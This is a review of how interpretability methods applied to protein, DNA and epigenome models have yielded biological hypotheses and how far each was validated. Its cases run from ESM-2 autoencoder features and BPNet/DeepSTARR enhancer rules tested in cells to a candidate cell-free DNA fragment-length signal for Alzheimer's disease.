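Feature 939 is active on one residue of the Nudix box, a motif in a family of enzymes. All the proteins that strongly activated it had the Nudix label except one, whose sequence around the active residue looked very similar to the labelled motifs. Simon and Zou found that InterPro, another database, lists a Nudix motif for this protein. Feature 436 similarly pointed to a missing label for the peptidase S1 domain, with about 80 active residues in the example, and InterPro again listed the domain. In both cases, InterPro confirms that the protein contains the motif or domain, but not its exact position.

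The third suggestion concerns feature 9046, which is active in bacterial enzymes that attach sugars to other molecules. For one of these enzymes, Swiss-Prot lists binding sites for a sugar-carrying molecule and a magnesium ion right next to the residues where the feature is active. Simon and Zou propose that the same positions are binding sites in related enzymes that have no such labels. They did not test this, and say it needs further validation.

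According to a review on PREreview, a site where researchers comment on preprints, finding the Nudix motif may not have required a language model. BLAST, a standard program that searches for similar sequences, might have found labelled relatives of the protein, and TrEMBL, a database of automatic labels, might already have listed the motif. This is a good objection, and InterPro's entry partly supports it, because another method had already found the motif. A feature that found a site these tools miss would be more valuable.

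The first two suggestions reach level 2. InterPro is a separate source, but it also recognises motifs and domains from sequences. Nobody tested these proteins in a laboratory. Simon and Zou write that apparent false positives often indicate missing labels, but they give examples rather than a rate.

Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, has a feature that its developers associated with prophages, which are viral genomes inserted into bacterial DNA. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding prophages, independently tested this feature on many genomes. In some, the feature was active only in prophages, but in others it was noisy or active in the wrong places. Its average score was 0.636, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is guessing, compared with 0.680 for a classifier built on Evo 2. A feature like this could be useful for screening, but its activity on an unlabelled sequence would be weak evidence of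 a prophage by itself.

### Steering: predictions and measurements

To change a feature without losing the information that the autoencoder fails to capture, Simon and Zou replace the activations $h$ with

$$h'=D(z')+\big(h-D(z)\big)$$

where $z$ lists the feature values, $z'$ is the same list with one or more values changed, and $D$ is the decoder. The term in brackets adds back the reconstruction error.

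Simon and Zou tested features associated with collagen-like proteins, in which every third residue is glycine. They gave ESM-2 a short sequence with a glycine and, three positions later, a hidden residue. When they amplified one of these features on the visible glycine only, ESM-2 gave glycine a higher probability at the hidden position too. Features that respond to glycine in general did not have this effect. In a longer sequence, the effect continued through several repeats and faded at about the fifth. This is level 1 evidence that the features help ESM-2 represent a repeating pattern, although the tests covered only a few simple sequences.

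*Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models through Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies the same general approach to a more complex target, steering the smallest ESM-2 model toward sequences with zinc finger domains. *Sparse Autoencoders in Protein Engineering Campaigns* reports that amplifying or removing certain features while a model generates enzymes raises the enzymes' predicted activity. The real enzymes might not be more active, partly because steering can push a model toward unusual sequences, on which the program that predicts activity may be less reliable.

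Parsan and colleagues turned down a feature associated with water-avoiding residues while giving ESMFold the unchanged sequence of myoglobin. The surface that water can reach grew by 31.5% in the predicted structure. Because myoglobin itself had not changed, the experiment shows how ESMFold uses the feature but reveals nothing new about the protein. They add that a simpler method, such as a linear probe, might have the same effect.

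### Loss-of-function variants

*Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* studies mutations that stop a protein from working. It includes laboratory measurements from deep mutational scanning, in which researchers make many variants of a protein and measure how well each one functions.

The study first finds features that match known functional sites, such as the place where a protein binds ATP. It then replaces one amino acid and counts the positions at which such a feature becomes less active than in the normal protein. A single replacement can affect many positions because ESM-2 computes each residue's activations from the whole sequence. Proteins with higher counts had lost more function in laboratory measurements, even though the method was not trained on those measurements.

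In five sets of measurements on kinases, enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other molecules, the silenced positions were concentrated in a region called subdomain IX. Biologists already knew that damage to this region severely impairs kinases. The features therefore count as a level 3 rediscovery, because their link to function holds in independent experiments.

The result would be more impressive if the features outperformed simpler scores. As Bulloni and colleagues explain, protein language models can already estimate a mutation's effect by comparing the probabilities of the two amino acids:

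$$\log\frac{p(\text{mutant})}{p(\text{normal})}$$

A strongly negative score suggests a harmful mutation. The features could also explain which function is lost, but a fair test would focus on mutations where the score is wrong.

Other work on variants relies entirely on model predictions. *GOLF*, which studies mutations in the protein myocilin, identifies important features by how well they predict scores from another model, EVE. Agreement between two models trained on evolutionary data is weaker evidence than agreement with laboratory results, because both models can make the same mistake.

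None of these studies used a laboratory experiment to confirm a new hypothesis that came from a feature. Simon and Zou's binding sites and the stabilising residues in nanobodies are still candidates. AMIR Lab's *AI as Biology's Digital Microscope* claims that tracing how a model's internal parts work together can reveal hidden functional sites, but this is the developers' own description of their method, ProtoMech. The field is growing quickly, so a confirmed case may exist elsewhere in the literature.

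### The least familiar features are the hardest to verify

Researchers usually call a feature interpretable because it matches something they already know. This makes sense for testing the method, but it hinders discovery, because the criterion excludes features that represent unknown biology along with those that represent nothing useful.

The preference for known biology starts before anyone labels a feature. Simon and Zou trained 20 autoencoders for each layer and kept the one whose features best matched Swiss-Prot concepts. If another autoencoder had isolated an unknown motif more clearly, they would have had no way to notice. They also didn't have the language model describe features that too few proteins activated strongly, which probably excluded some of the rarest patterns.

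Databases also cover some kinds of biology much better than others. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* reports that the main database of short motifs in plants, animals and other eukaryotes contained only about 350 in 2025, because finding one takes a lot of laboratory work. Parsan and colleagues found a similar imbalance, with their larger model's features matching about 76% of the protein domains in their list but at most 16% of the short motifs. Short motifs are therefore a likely place to find undiscovered biology, but researchers have few known examples to check candidates against.

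Some unlabelled features will also be accidents of training, and Parsan and colleagues acknowledge that their results may depend on the autoencoder's random starting point. Before testing an unfamiliar feature in a laboratory, researchers could check whether it appears in several autoencoders and whether removing it changes the model's predictions.

Labels that do not depend on known functions would also help. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026) examines whether features correspond to the local shape of the protein chain. Researchers can calculate this shape for any protein with a known structure, even if nobody knows what it does.

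Researchers could repeat the analysis of loss-of-function variants with features that match no known concept, looking for ones whose silencing correlates with a loss of function in the laboratory. They would need to compare the residues each feature marks with other equally conserved residues, since mutations at conserved positions tend to be harmful anyway. If mutations at the marked residues did more damage, the feature would be worth investigating even if no one yet knew what it represented.

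## Rules of gene regulation read from DNA models and tested in cells

Researchers who study gene regulation have used laboratory experiments to confirm some of the new hypotheses they drew from DNA models, because they can rewrite a stretch of DNA and measure what changes. None of the protein studies included a laboratory experiment that confirmed a new hypothesis drawn from a model feature.

Nearly all of an animal's cells carry the same genes, and proteins called transcription factors help determine which genes are active in each cell. A transcription factor binds to DNA at a short pattern of bases, its motif. Many motifs lie together in enhancers, stretches of DNA that increase a gene's activity. Biologists know many motifs, but the motifs alone do not explain how an enhancer works, and many copies of a motif have no protein bound to them. The number, order and spacing of motifs, called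 their syntax, may explain why proteins bind to some copies and not others. Some biologists have proposed that enhancers need a strict arrangement of motifs, and others that almost any arrangement will work.

### From binding data to motifs

In *Base-resolution models of transcription factor binding reveal soft motif syntax*, Avsec, Weilert and colleagues (2021) studied the transcription factors Oct4, Sox2, Nanog and Klf4 in mouse embryonic stem cells. They located each one with ChIP-nexus, in which researchers fix the proteins to the DNA, pull out one protein with an antibody, and let an enzyme digest the DNA until it reaches the protein. The ends of the remaining fragments mark the protein's position almost to the base.

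Their network, BPNet, receives 1,000 bases of DNA and predicts how many fragments end at each position. For each factor and each strand of the DNA, training minimises

$$-\log p_{\text{mult}}(k\mid\hat p,n)+\lambda\big(\log(1+n)-\log(1+\hat n)\big)^2$$

$k$ lists the measured counts at each position, $n$ is their total, $\hat p$ is the predicted share for each position and $\hat n$ is the predicted total. The left-hand term penalises errors in the shape of the binding profile, and the right-hand term errors in its total. On three chromosomes left out of training, BPNet predicted the positions of strong binding about as well as a repeat of the experiment did. It predicted totals less well, with a rank correlation of 0.62, against 0.94 between repeats.

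To find out which bases BPNet relies on, the researchers used an attribution method called DeepLIFT. It compares the prediction for a sequence $x$ with the prediction for a blank reference $r$ and divides the difference among the bases:

$$f(x)-f(r)=\sum_i c_i$$

A second program, TF-MoDISco, collects short stretches of DNA with high scores $c_i$, aligns them and groups similar ones. The average scores within a group describe a motif.

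The traditional approach instead looks for patterns that occur more often than expected by chance. Of the 51 patterns that TF-MoDISco found, 18 were more than 40 bases long, and most of these overlapped repeated elements, mainly the remains of ancient viruses that had copied themselves around the genome. Because these copies share an ancestor, they are almost identical throughout, and a method that counts bases would highlight the whole stretch. The attribution scores highlighted only the short parts that BPNet used to predict binding.

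Frequent spacings can mislead in the same way, because a spacing can be common without having any function. Among the most common 1% of distances between pairs of motifs, 83% came from remnants of viral DNA in the genome.

### Nanog and the turns of the helix

To study spacing, Avsec and colleagues treated the trained network as a substitute for the laboratory. They inserted motif A into random DNA and recorded the height $h_A$ of the predicted binding peak. They then added motif B at distance $d$ and calculated

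$$\text{interaction}(d)=\frac{h_{AB}(d)}{h_A}$$

A value of 1.5 would mean B increases predicted binding at A by half. The researchers also did the reverse with real DNA, replacing one motif of a natural pair with random bases, and found similar patterns.

A second Nanog motif increased predicted Nanog binding, but the increase rose and fell as the distance between the motifs grew. The attribution scores around Nanog motifs rose and fell with the same period, about 10.5 bases. The DNA helix makes a full turn every 10 to 11 bases, so motifs separated by a multiple of this distance are on the same side of the helix.

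The pattern recurred in five networks trained on different parts of the data. Once the researchers knew what to look for, they also found it without the network, in the distances between Nanog motifs in the genome and in the binding measurements, where Nanog bound more strongly at the preferred distances. *MEPP*, which relates motif positions to binding strength without using BPNet, also found a period of about 10 bases for Sox2 motifs around Nanog motifs. It used a different type of binding data, though again from mouse embryonic stem cells. The spacing preference therefore at least partly reaches level 3.

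BPNet also predicted that some factors increase the binding of others but not the reverse. For example, a Sox2 motif increased Nanog binding, but a Nanog motif did not increase Sox2 binding. The motif that Oct4 and Sox2 share increased the binding of other factors up to about 150 bases away. That is roughly the length of DNA in a nucleosome, where DNA is wrapped around a protein spool, so Oct4 and Sox2 may increase binding by opening packed DNA.

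### Two edits in mouse stem cells

The researchers tested some of these predictions by editing the genome with CRISPR. They chose a site on chromosome 10 where a Sox2 motif and a Nanog motif lie about 120 bases apart. In some cells they changed two bases of the Sox2 motif, and in others two bases of the Nanog motif. They grew three separate cell lines for each edit and measured the binding of both factors again.

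| Edited motif | Sox2 binding | Nanog binding |
|---|---|---|
| Sox2 | Lost at the edited motif | Almost gone near the edit, and lower at the Nanog motif |
| Nanog | No noticeable change | Lost at the edited motif, and lower nearby |

BPNet had predicted all four results. Any biologist would expect a factor to stop binding when its own motif is broken, so the most informative result is that breaking the Sox2 motif reduced Nanog binding, but breaking the Nanog motif did not reduce Sox2 binding. If the two factors simply helped each other, breaking either motif should have reduced the binding of both. The one-way effect reaches level 4, although only at one site in one cell type.

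The edits did not test the spacing preference, because neither changed the distance between motifs. The paper's abstract nevertheless says that CRISPR mutations validated both the helical pattern and the one-way effects. The loss of periodic Nanog binding around the broken Nanog motif is consistent with the preference but doesn't show that the distance matters. A direct test would insert five bases between two nearby motifs, turning them to opposite sides of the helix, and then ten in total, bringing them back. Binding should fall with five extra bases and largely recover with ten.

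### Thousands of altered enhancers

A factor can bind to DNA without affecting any gene, so de Almeida, Reiter and colleagues modelled enhancer activity directly in *DeepSTARR predicts enhancer activity from DNA sequence* (2021; published in *Nature Genetics* in 2022). They measured activity in S2 cells, a fruit fly cell line, using STARR-seq, in which researchers put DNA fragments into small rings of DNA, insert the rings into cells and count the RNA that each fragment produces. They used two promoters (the sequences where the copying of a gene starts), one typical of genes that control development and one typical of housekeeping genes, which most cells need.

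The DeepSTARR network predicts developmental and housekeeping activity from 249 bases of DNA. On a chromosome left out of training, its predictions correlated with the measurements at 0.68 for developmental and 0.74 for housekeeping activity. Repeats of the experiment correlated with each other at 0.73 and 0.76, so there was little room for improvement.

De Almeida and colleagues then used attribution and TF-MoDISco to find the motifs important to DeepSTARR's predictions, and made 4,960 mutations to test them. Destroying any of eight motifs predicted to be important for developmental enhancers weakened those enhancers but not the housekeeping ones. Destroying any of four housekeeping motifs weakened only the housekeeping enhancers, and mutating random stretches of the same length had no effect. Some important motifs, such as SREBP, were hardly more common in developmental enhancers than elsewhere,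 so a search for unusually common motifs would have missed them.

More surprisingly, identical copies of a motif can differ greatly in importance. In 57% of the enhancers with several copies of a motif, destroying one copy had at least twice the effect of destroying another. Analysis of DeepSTARR suggested that the neighbouring bases explain part of the difference. The researchers tested this in 47 enhancers that each had a strong and a weak copy of the GATA motif, by swapping the two bases on either side. Giving the strong copy the weak copy's neighbours reduced activity, and the opposite swap increased it. This is good level 4 evidence because only the bases around the core motif changed.

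For spacing, they inserted pairs of motifs into 60 random sequences and calculated

$$C(d)=\frac{a_{AB}(d)}{a_A+a_B-a_0}$$

where $a_0$ is the predicted activity of the random sequence alone, $a_A$ and $a_B$ are the activities with one motif, and $a_{AB}(d)$ is the activity with both at distance $d$. If the activities are 1, 3 and 2, two motifs that simply add their effects should give 4. An activity of 6 would give a $C$ of 1.5, which means that the motifs reinforce each other.

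Two GATA motifs reinforced each other only when they were more than about 25 bases apart, whereas GATA and another motif, AP-1, worked best close together. In the laboratory tests, too, destroying a GATA motif did more damage when the other GATA motif was over 50 bases away than when it was within 25, and destroying an AP-1 motif did more damage when a GATA motif was close.

The spacing test is less direct than the exchange of neighbouring bases, because the researchers compared enhancers in which the distances between motifs already differed instead of moving motifs. Those enhancers may also differ in other ways, and only 14 of the GATA mutations involved close pairs. *Enhancers display constrained sequence flexibility and context-specific modulation of motif function* reports more direct tests in the same type of cell, in which eight types of motif were pasted into 763 positions in 496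 enhancers. The tests confirmed that a motif's effect depends on its surroundings. When important motifs were replaced with each of the 65,536 possible sequences of eight bases, hundreds of the sequences worked, so the rules leave considerable freedom.

### Building enhancers from random DNA

De Almeida and colleagues also used DeepSTARR to design enhancers. They predicted the activity of a billion random sequences that do not occur in the fly genome, chose 249 with a wide range of predictions, and measured their activity in S2 cells. Predicted and measured activity correlated at 0.62, and the best sequences were as active as the strongest natural enhancers.

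This is an impressive test of the network but a weaker test of the rules people read from it, because the researchers chose the sequences by predicted activity. Those predictions draw on everything DeepSTARR has learned, including patterns nobody has described, so the experiment could have succeeded even if the researchers had misunderstood how the network makes its predictions.

Three of the synthetic enhancers each had two GATA and two AP-1 motifs, but their measured activities ranged from 0.87 to 630. Only the strongest followed the preferred spacings. The three sequences also differed in the rest of their bases, so spacing may explain only part of the difference in activity. Measuring sequences that differ only in spacing would show how much it explains.

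### What Evo 2's features match

Evo 2 is a much more general model than BPNet and DeepSTARR, which learned to predict measurements. It learned from DNA sequences alone, using 9 trillion bases from all domains of life. Arc Institute developed it with several universities, the chip company NVIDIA and the interpretability company Goodfire (*Evo 2*, 2026).

*Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) reports internal representations that match transcription factor binding sites, parts of protein structures, prophages, and the boundaries between exons (the parts of a gene that cells keep in the final RNA) and introns (the parts they cut out). Guan, He and Zhang (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models*, also found features that match transcription factor motifs, so a model can learn such features without being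 as large as Evo 2. All of these are rediscoveries. The prophage feature is the best tested, and its mixed results in *LAMBDA* put it partly at level 3.

*LAMBDA* also looked for unannotated prophages by scanning 80 bacterial genomes with classifiers built on several DNA models, including Evo 2. It found 305 regions that were flagged by at least two classifiers but missing from the published list of prophages. Researchers then examined the genes in each region and judged 22 regions to be likely prophages and 92 to be possible ones. The other 191 had only a weak signal, looked like other kinds of mobile DNA or were unlikely to be prophages. Agreement between models was of limited help. Among the regions that ten or more flagged, nine were likely prophages and ten had only a weak signal.

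These candidates came from the classifiers, not from the sparse autoencoder's feature. The review also relied on what biologists already know about phage genes, so it could not confirm an unfamiliar type of prophage. A laboratory could show that a candidate is an active prophage by making the bacterium release virus particles.

The *Nature* paper reports that Evo 2 generated DNA with intended patterns of accessibility (how open the DNA is to proteins) and that experiments confirmed some of these designs. Other predictive models guided the design and a search selected among Evo 2's proposals, so the result supports the combined system and does not test what any feature means. *Genome-Factory* (2025), which offers sparse autoencoders as a tool for DNA models, similarly describes them as a first step and not a validated method of biological discovery.

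### Why these rules are easier to test

Geneticists can test a rule about DNA sequence by changing the sequence itself, for example by replacing two bases and leaving the rest of the genome alone. By contrast, cosmologists cannot move a dark matter halo, and oceanographers cannot make the waves in a real sea steeper while keeping everything else the same. STARR-seq tests thousands of altered sequences at once, so researchers can check whether a rule holds on average and where it fails.

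Proteins are also easy to mutate, so this cannot be the whole explanation. BPNet and DeepSTARR predict a particular measurement, so any rule read from them predicts how a mutation should change that measurement. A feature in Evo 2 or a protein language model may mark an important pattern, but it does not show what the pattern does, so researchers have to guess its function before they can design an experiment.

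The tests of BPNet and DeepSTARR mostly repeated the type of measurement used in training, so they can confirm that a sequence affects the measurement but may miss a peculiarity of the technique. STARR-seq, for example, removes an enhancer from its chromosome, where packed DNA might keep it inactive. The DeepSTARR researchers did test their three strongest synthetic enhancers with a different method, which measures the light from an enzyme, and all three worked.

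### From one type of cell to a general mechanism

Different cell types contain different transcription factors, so a rule that holds in one may fail in another. *ChromBPNet*, which extends BPNet to DNA accessibility, found some motifs that matter in many cell types and others that matter in only one. *Interpreting regulatory mechanisms of Hippo signaling through a deep learning sequence model* applied BPNet to mouse trophoblast stem cells, which give rise to the placenta, but this first required new binding data from those cells.

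Even within mouse embryonic stem cells, a rule about binding may not apply to other steps of gene regulation. *Widespread low-affinity motifs enhance chromatin accessibility and regulatory potential in mESCs* trained one network on binding and another on accessibility. Only the binding network found the Nanog motif. The spacing of Nanog motifs may therefore affect where Nanog binds without doing much to open the DNA.

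The best evidence that some rules are more general comes from de Almeida and colleagues' experiments on a human colon cancer cell line. Copies of the same motif again differed in importance, and AP-1 and ETS motifs again mattered more when they were close together. DeepSTARR, trained only on fly DNA, predicted the importance of individual AP-1 motifs in human enhancers with a correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.52 for a simple model fitted to the human data. So part of what DeepSTARR learned about AP-1 applies to a very distant species. But distances between motifs explained only about 8% of the variation in the effects of mutations in the human enhancers, and neighbouring bases about 14%.

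Living tissue is harder to predict than a uniform line of cells. *Computational blueprints for cell fate programming* warns that models trained on cultured cells may work poorly in living organisms. *Targeted design of synthetic enhancers for selected tissues in the Drosophila embryo* describes models trained for five tissues of the fly embryo. Depending on the model, between 13% and 76% of the enhancers predicted to be active were active. *Predictive design of tissue-specific mammalian enhancers that function in the mouse embryo* describes synthetic enhancers that work in mouse embryos, but the researchers first adapted their networks to enhancers with known activity in particular tissues, so the result does not show that rules from cultured cells would have been enough.

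A physical explanation for a rule would help predict where it should hold. Avsec and colleagues suggest that Nanog's spacing preference may arise because it touches partner proteins on the same side of the helix, or because it binds to the exposed side of DNA wrapped around a nucleosome. Changing the distance between motifs could show that spacing matters, but not which explanation is right, because both predict that result. To distinguish them, researchers could alter the part of Nanog that touches its partners without changing how it binds DNA. If the preference disappeared, contact between the proteins would be the likely cause, and the rule should then apply only in cells that contain those partners.

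## A candidate blood signal for Alzheimer's disease

Geneticists could test the rules they read from BPNet and DeepSTARR by rewriting DNA in cells. A claim about how the blood of people with Alzheimer's differs from other people's needs different evidence, starting with measurements on new patients. Goodfire, the interpretability company that worked on Evo 2, and Prima Mente, which develops AI models for neurodegenerative disease, made such a claim in January 2026. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* reports that the predictions of a model that detects Alzheimer's from DNA in the blood depend mostly on how long the pieces of DNA are.

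### Why the length of a DNA fragment is informative

When cells die, enzymes cut up their DNA, and some of the pieces, called cell-free DNA (cfDNA), reach the blood. Most cfDNA comes from blood cells, but other tissues contribute. Half of it disappears within about 15 to 30 minutes, so a blood sample mainly reflects cells that died recently.

Inside a cell, DNA winds around protein spools to form nucleosomes, and the enzymes cut most easily between them. According to *Cell-free DNA size deconvolution resolves nucleosomal origins and reveals tumor-associated fragmentomic alterations* (2026), about 147 bases wrap around each spool, and another protein protects roughly 20 more. This is why the most common fragment length in blood plasma is about 167 bases.

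Cells of different types space their nucleosomes differently, partly because they use different genes. The lengths of DNA fragments from one region of the genome can therefore help identify which cells released them. Fragment lengths also depend on which enzymes were active and how the cells died. Tumour DNA tends to be in shorter fragments than other DNA in the blood. *Circulating cell-free DNA fragmentation is a stepwise and conserved process* found a higher proportion of short fragments in 438 cancer patients than in 901 healthy people.

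### What Pleiades learned from

The largest version of Prima Mente's model, Pleiades, has 7 billion parameters. The preprint that introduced it, *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades* (2025), describes a proprietary training set of 1.9 trillion tokens of human DNA. Each token is either one base or a marker that the base carries a methyl group. Methylation, the attachment of methyl groups to DNA, helps control which genes are active and differs between cell types.

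To detect Alzheimer's, Prima Mente added a classifier to Pleiades. Pleiades turns each DNA fragment into a list of activations, and the classifier combines the lists for each region of the genome, then combines the regions into one prediction per person. The classifier uses only regions where methylation differs between cell types relevant to Alzheimer's. The training data contained more than 30 billion fragments from an Oxford University study of 81 people, about half of whom had a clinical diagnosis of Alzheimer's. The patients and controls were similar in age and sex.

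The trade publication GEN reports a "success rate" of 89% for early-stage Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease, which rose to 97% when Prima Mente added protein measurements, but GEN doesn't say what the rate measures. According to Decoding Bio's *BioByte 127*, the preprint's authors acknowledged that it was hard to tell which biological mechanisms were behind the predictions.

### From nine features to eleven measurements

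Goodfire first trained probes on Pleiades' last layer. The probes predicted a fragment's length and methylation accurately, and its position in the genome less accurately. To find out what the classifier uses, Goodfire then trained a sparse autoencoder and applied gradient attribution. Nine features accounted for most of the classification performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length.

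The role of fragment length surprised Goodfire, which had expected methylation to matter most. But *Circulating Cell-free DNA Fragmentomics Detection and Beyond*, a 2025 review by Liu, Li and colleagues, notes that fragments with less methylation are generally shorter, so a feature that correlates with length could also partly track methylation. Researchers could separate the two by giving Pleiades artificial fragments of the same length with different methylation.

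Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection*, written for potential customers, says the team also removed the dominant signals to look for weaker ones. The research post does not describe how this affected the predictions. The account of the classifier therefore rests mainly on attribution and is only partly at level 1.

Goodfire also plotted the activations in three dimensions, where they formed a U-shaped curve ordered by fragment length. The team measured how sharply the curve bends at each length, hoping to find lengths that Pleiades represents especially precisely. The post puts the smallest bend at about 167 bases in one passage but lists 167 among the peaks in another. Because these descriptions contradict each other, the curve adds little to the argument.

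The next step was to see whether fragment lengths could predict Alzheimer's without Pleiades. Goodfire took 354 regions of the genome and calculated seven measurements for each, such as the average length and the share of fragments too short to wrap fully around a nucleosome core. This gave 2,478 candidates. To select among them, the team resampled the 81 people 100 times and kept the 11 measurements that the selection procedure chose in at least 90 of the samples. A logistic regression then combined them:

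$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=b+\sum_{k=1}^{11}w_kx_k$$

Here $p$ is the estimated probability of Alzheimer's, $x_k$ is a measurement and $w_k$ is its fitted weight. Goodfire seems to have fitted the regression to the people's diagnoses rather than to Pleiades' outputs, although it calls this distillation. The regression therefore tests whether fragment length predicts the disease, which is more useful to know than whether a simple formula can imitate Pleiades.

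Resampling does little to rule out chance findings. With 2,478 candidates, some will separate patients from controls by luck, and those differences would tend to reappear in the resamples because they contain the same 81 people. Whether the result holds depends on how the 11 measurements perform in other people.

### Results on 25 people

Goodfire tested the regression on 25 people from a separate group, OPTIMA. For comparison, the team used the same procedure to build classifiers from methylation and from estimates of which cell types the DNA came from. It also tried combinations, and tested the final classifier on people with Parkinson's disease.

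| Measurements | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell type | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| Length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67–0.99 |
| Length and cell type | 0.83 | 0.65–0.96 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |
| Final classifier, Parkinson's data | 0.51 | 0.41–0.62 |

An AUROC of 0.78 means that the classifier scores a random patient higher than a random control 78% of the time. The interval runs from 0.56, barely better than guessing, to 0.95, about as good as the best blood tests. For example, the Los Angeles Times' *ADAPT Study Outlines Dual Cut-Point Protocol for Plasma p-tau217* reports an AUROC of 0.947 for a test of the protein p-tau217, judged against markers in spinal fluid.

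The interval is wide because the sample has only 25 people. If 12 of them had Alzheimer's, moving one patient from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower the AUROC by 0.083. That is more than the improvement from 0.78 to 0.84, so the evidence that methylation and cell type add anything is very weak. With 100 patients and 100 controls, a standard approximation gives an interval of about 0.72 to 0.84 for an AUROC of 0.78.

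Goodfire's claim that fragment length generalises better than the other measurements is also uncertain. The intervals for length and methylation overlap from 0.56 to 0.79. This overlap does not rule out a real difference, particularly since both measurements were tested on the same 25 people, but Goodfire gives no interval for the difference.

Even if the true AUROC is 0.78, the signal would not make a useful screening test. Such a test might detect 80% of people with the disease while wrongly flagging 40% of healthy people. Among 1,000 people, 100 of whom have the disease, it would detect 80 cases and wrongly flag 360 healthy people.

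Goodfire thinks the Parkinson's result suggests that the signal may be specific to Alzheimer's rather than a general sign of neurodegeneration. That is possible, but a classifier that had learned a peculiarity of the Alzheimer's samples would also fail on Parkinson's data. To show specificity, Goodfire would need to test samples from people with several diseases, all collected and sequenced in the same way.

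### Could the handling of the blood explain it?

Fragment length is sensitive to how a sample is handled before sequencing. Liu and colleagues list several factors, including the type of tube, the delay before separating the plasma, storage temperature, freezing and thawing, and the DNA preparation method. If a memory clinic collected the patients' blood and a research centre collected the controls', a classifier could learn to tell the two places apart.

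Goodfire tried to reduce such effects by ranking each person's regions against one another on each type of measurement. Suppose the average fragment lengths in three regions are 160, 165 and 170 bases. If a laboratory's method makes every fragment seem five bases shorter, the order stays the same and the error disappears. But if a problem raises only the first region's average, to 172, the order changes. A delay before processing could cause this kind of uneven error, because white blood cells in the tube release their own DNA. Some of Goodfire's 11 measurements come from regions associated with immune cells.

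A person's condition on the day can also affect fragment lengths. The review by Liu and colleagues describes a study in which healthy people had more short fragments 30 minutes after a meal and fewer after two hours. Age may also affect fragment lengths. *Genomic and fragmentomic landscapes of cell-free DNA in aging and disease*, a study of 1,446 people, reports that the distribution of lengths changes with age, although an earlier study found no significant effect on the basic distribution. The Oxford patients and controls were of similar ages, but it also matters whether this was true within OPTIMA.

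The test on OPTIMA is the strongest evidence against these explanations. Its participants differed from the Oxford group in age and method of diagnosis, and Goodfire also expected differences in collection or sequencing. A pattern that arose by accident in one study should not usually help a classifier in another. With only 25 people, though, the pattern could have helped by chance, or both studies could have handled patients differently from controls in similar ways. The finding is provisionally at level 3 because the data are independent but too few to support much confidence.

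Goodfire acknowledges most of this. Its post calls the work an early proof of concept and says that fragment length might reflect either the disease or a confounding factor. It also reports that the informative regions lie near genes with known or plausible links to Alzheimer's, but says more work is needed to show that the regions regulate those genes. Their closeness to these genes is weak support anyway, because the team started with regions relevant to cell types involved in the disease.

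### Earlier signs of a link

The post says that earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to methylation but not to fragment length, and that nobody had systematically studied fragment patterns in the disease. A systematic study may well be new, but fragment length had already been linked to Alzheimer's. Liu and colleagues cite a 2020 conference abstract by Santamaria and others that compared fragments from Alzheimer's patients and healthy older people. The two groups had similar amounts of cfDNA overall, but the patients had significantly less at the peaks near 166 and 500 bases. *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Alzheimer’s Disease Genetic Research* also mentions a difference in fragmentation as a possible diagnostic sign.

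This older result makes Goodfire's finding somewhat more believable, because it came from other researchers who did not use Pleiades. It is not a replication, because the abstract concerned the total amount of DNA at certain lengths, while Goodfire's regression uses relative rankings of particular regions, and a change in one need not change the other.

Researchers had also found signs of altered fragments in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a neurodegenerative disease that destroys the nerve cells that control movement. Heuer (2024) reports in a poster that people with ALS had shorter fragments than healthy people in two separate groups. If shorter fragments accompany many kinds of cell death, they may be of little use for identifying which disease a person has. The Parkinson's result is some evidence against this, but a comparison with ALS would be a harder test.

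### Choosing which hypothesis to test first

Someone could have tried fragment length as a signal for Alzheimer's without a 7-billion-parameter model, because cancer researchers had been using it for years and anyone with the sequencing data can calculate it. The seven measurements came partly from the cancer literature, and the resampling procedure, not Pleiades, reduced the 2,478 candidates to 11. Pleiades helped set the length ranges, but the important lengths were already known from the size of a nucleosome.

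Goodfire claims a more modest role for interpretability, which it calls "hypothesis triage". A blood sample can be measured in many ways, and the model's internals pointed to length as the first thing to test. This is a sensible use of an uncertain method, because a wrong suggestion wastes only the time spent testing it. It also avoids treating an explanation of the model as a discovery about the disease.

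In this case, the choice saved little work. Goodfire used the same procedure to build classifiers from all three kinds of measurement, and a team without Pleiades could have done the same and found that length performed best. Choosing what to test should be more valuable when each test takes months in a laboratory. Goodfire says Prima Mente had thousands of possible biomarkers and limited laboratory time.

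One example cannot show that triage works, because nobody reports how often a model's suggestions fail. A fair test would cover several diseases, with one team ranking hypotheses by examining a model and another ranking them from published research. Both teams would fix their rankings before testing the hypotheses on new patients. If the first team's top hypotheses held up more often, examining the model would have been worth the effort.

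### Commercial interests and the wait for validation

Goodfire and Prima Mente both benefit if people believe the result. Goodfire sells interpretability services, and Prima Mente, which was its customer, wants regulatory approval for a diagnostic test. Goodfire's sales page, *Uncharted discoveries, unlocked from the models you built*, calls the result "the first major finding in the natural sciences" from reverse-engineering a foundation model, which is hard to reconcile with the caution of Goodfire's own research post. The companies' interests don't make the numbers wrong, but they are a good reason to want an independent test.

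No larger validation study, peer-reviewed article on the finding or independent replication seems to have appeared by early October 2026. Goodfire wrote in January that validation in larger groups was under way, and it promises a publication in its customer account. *Generating and decoding methylated DNA with a Human Epigenetic Foundation Model*, a 2026 conference paper on Pleiades, reports in its abstract that the model can handle several tasks with cfDNA, but does not mention Alzheimer's or fragment length. According to GEN, Prima Mente is also running a clinical study called SANDBOX at 15 UK sites. The study could provide the patients for a proper test of the finding.

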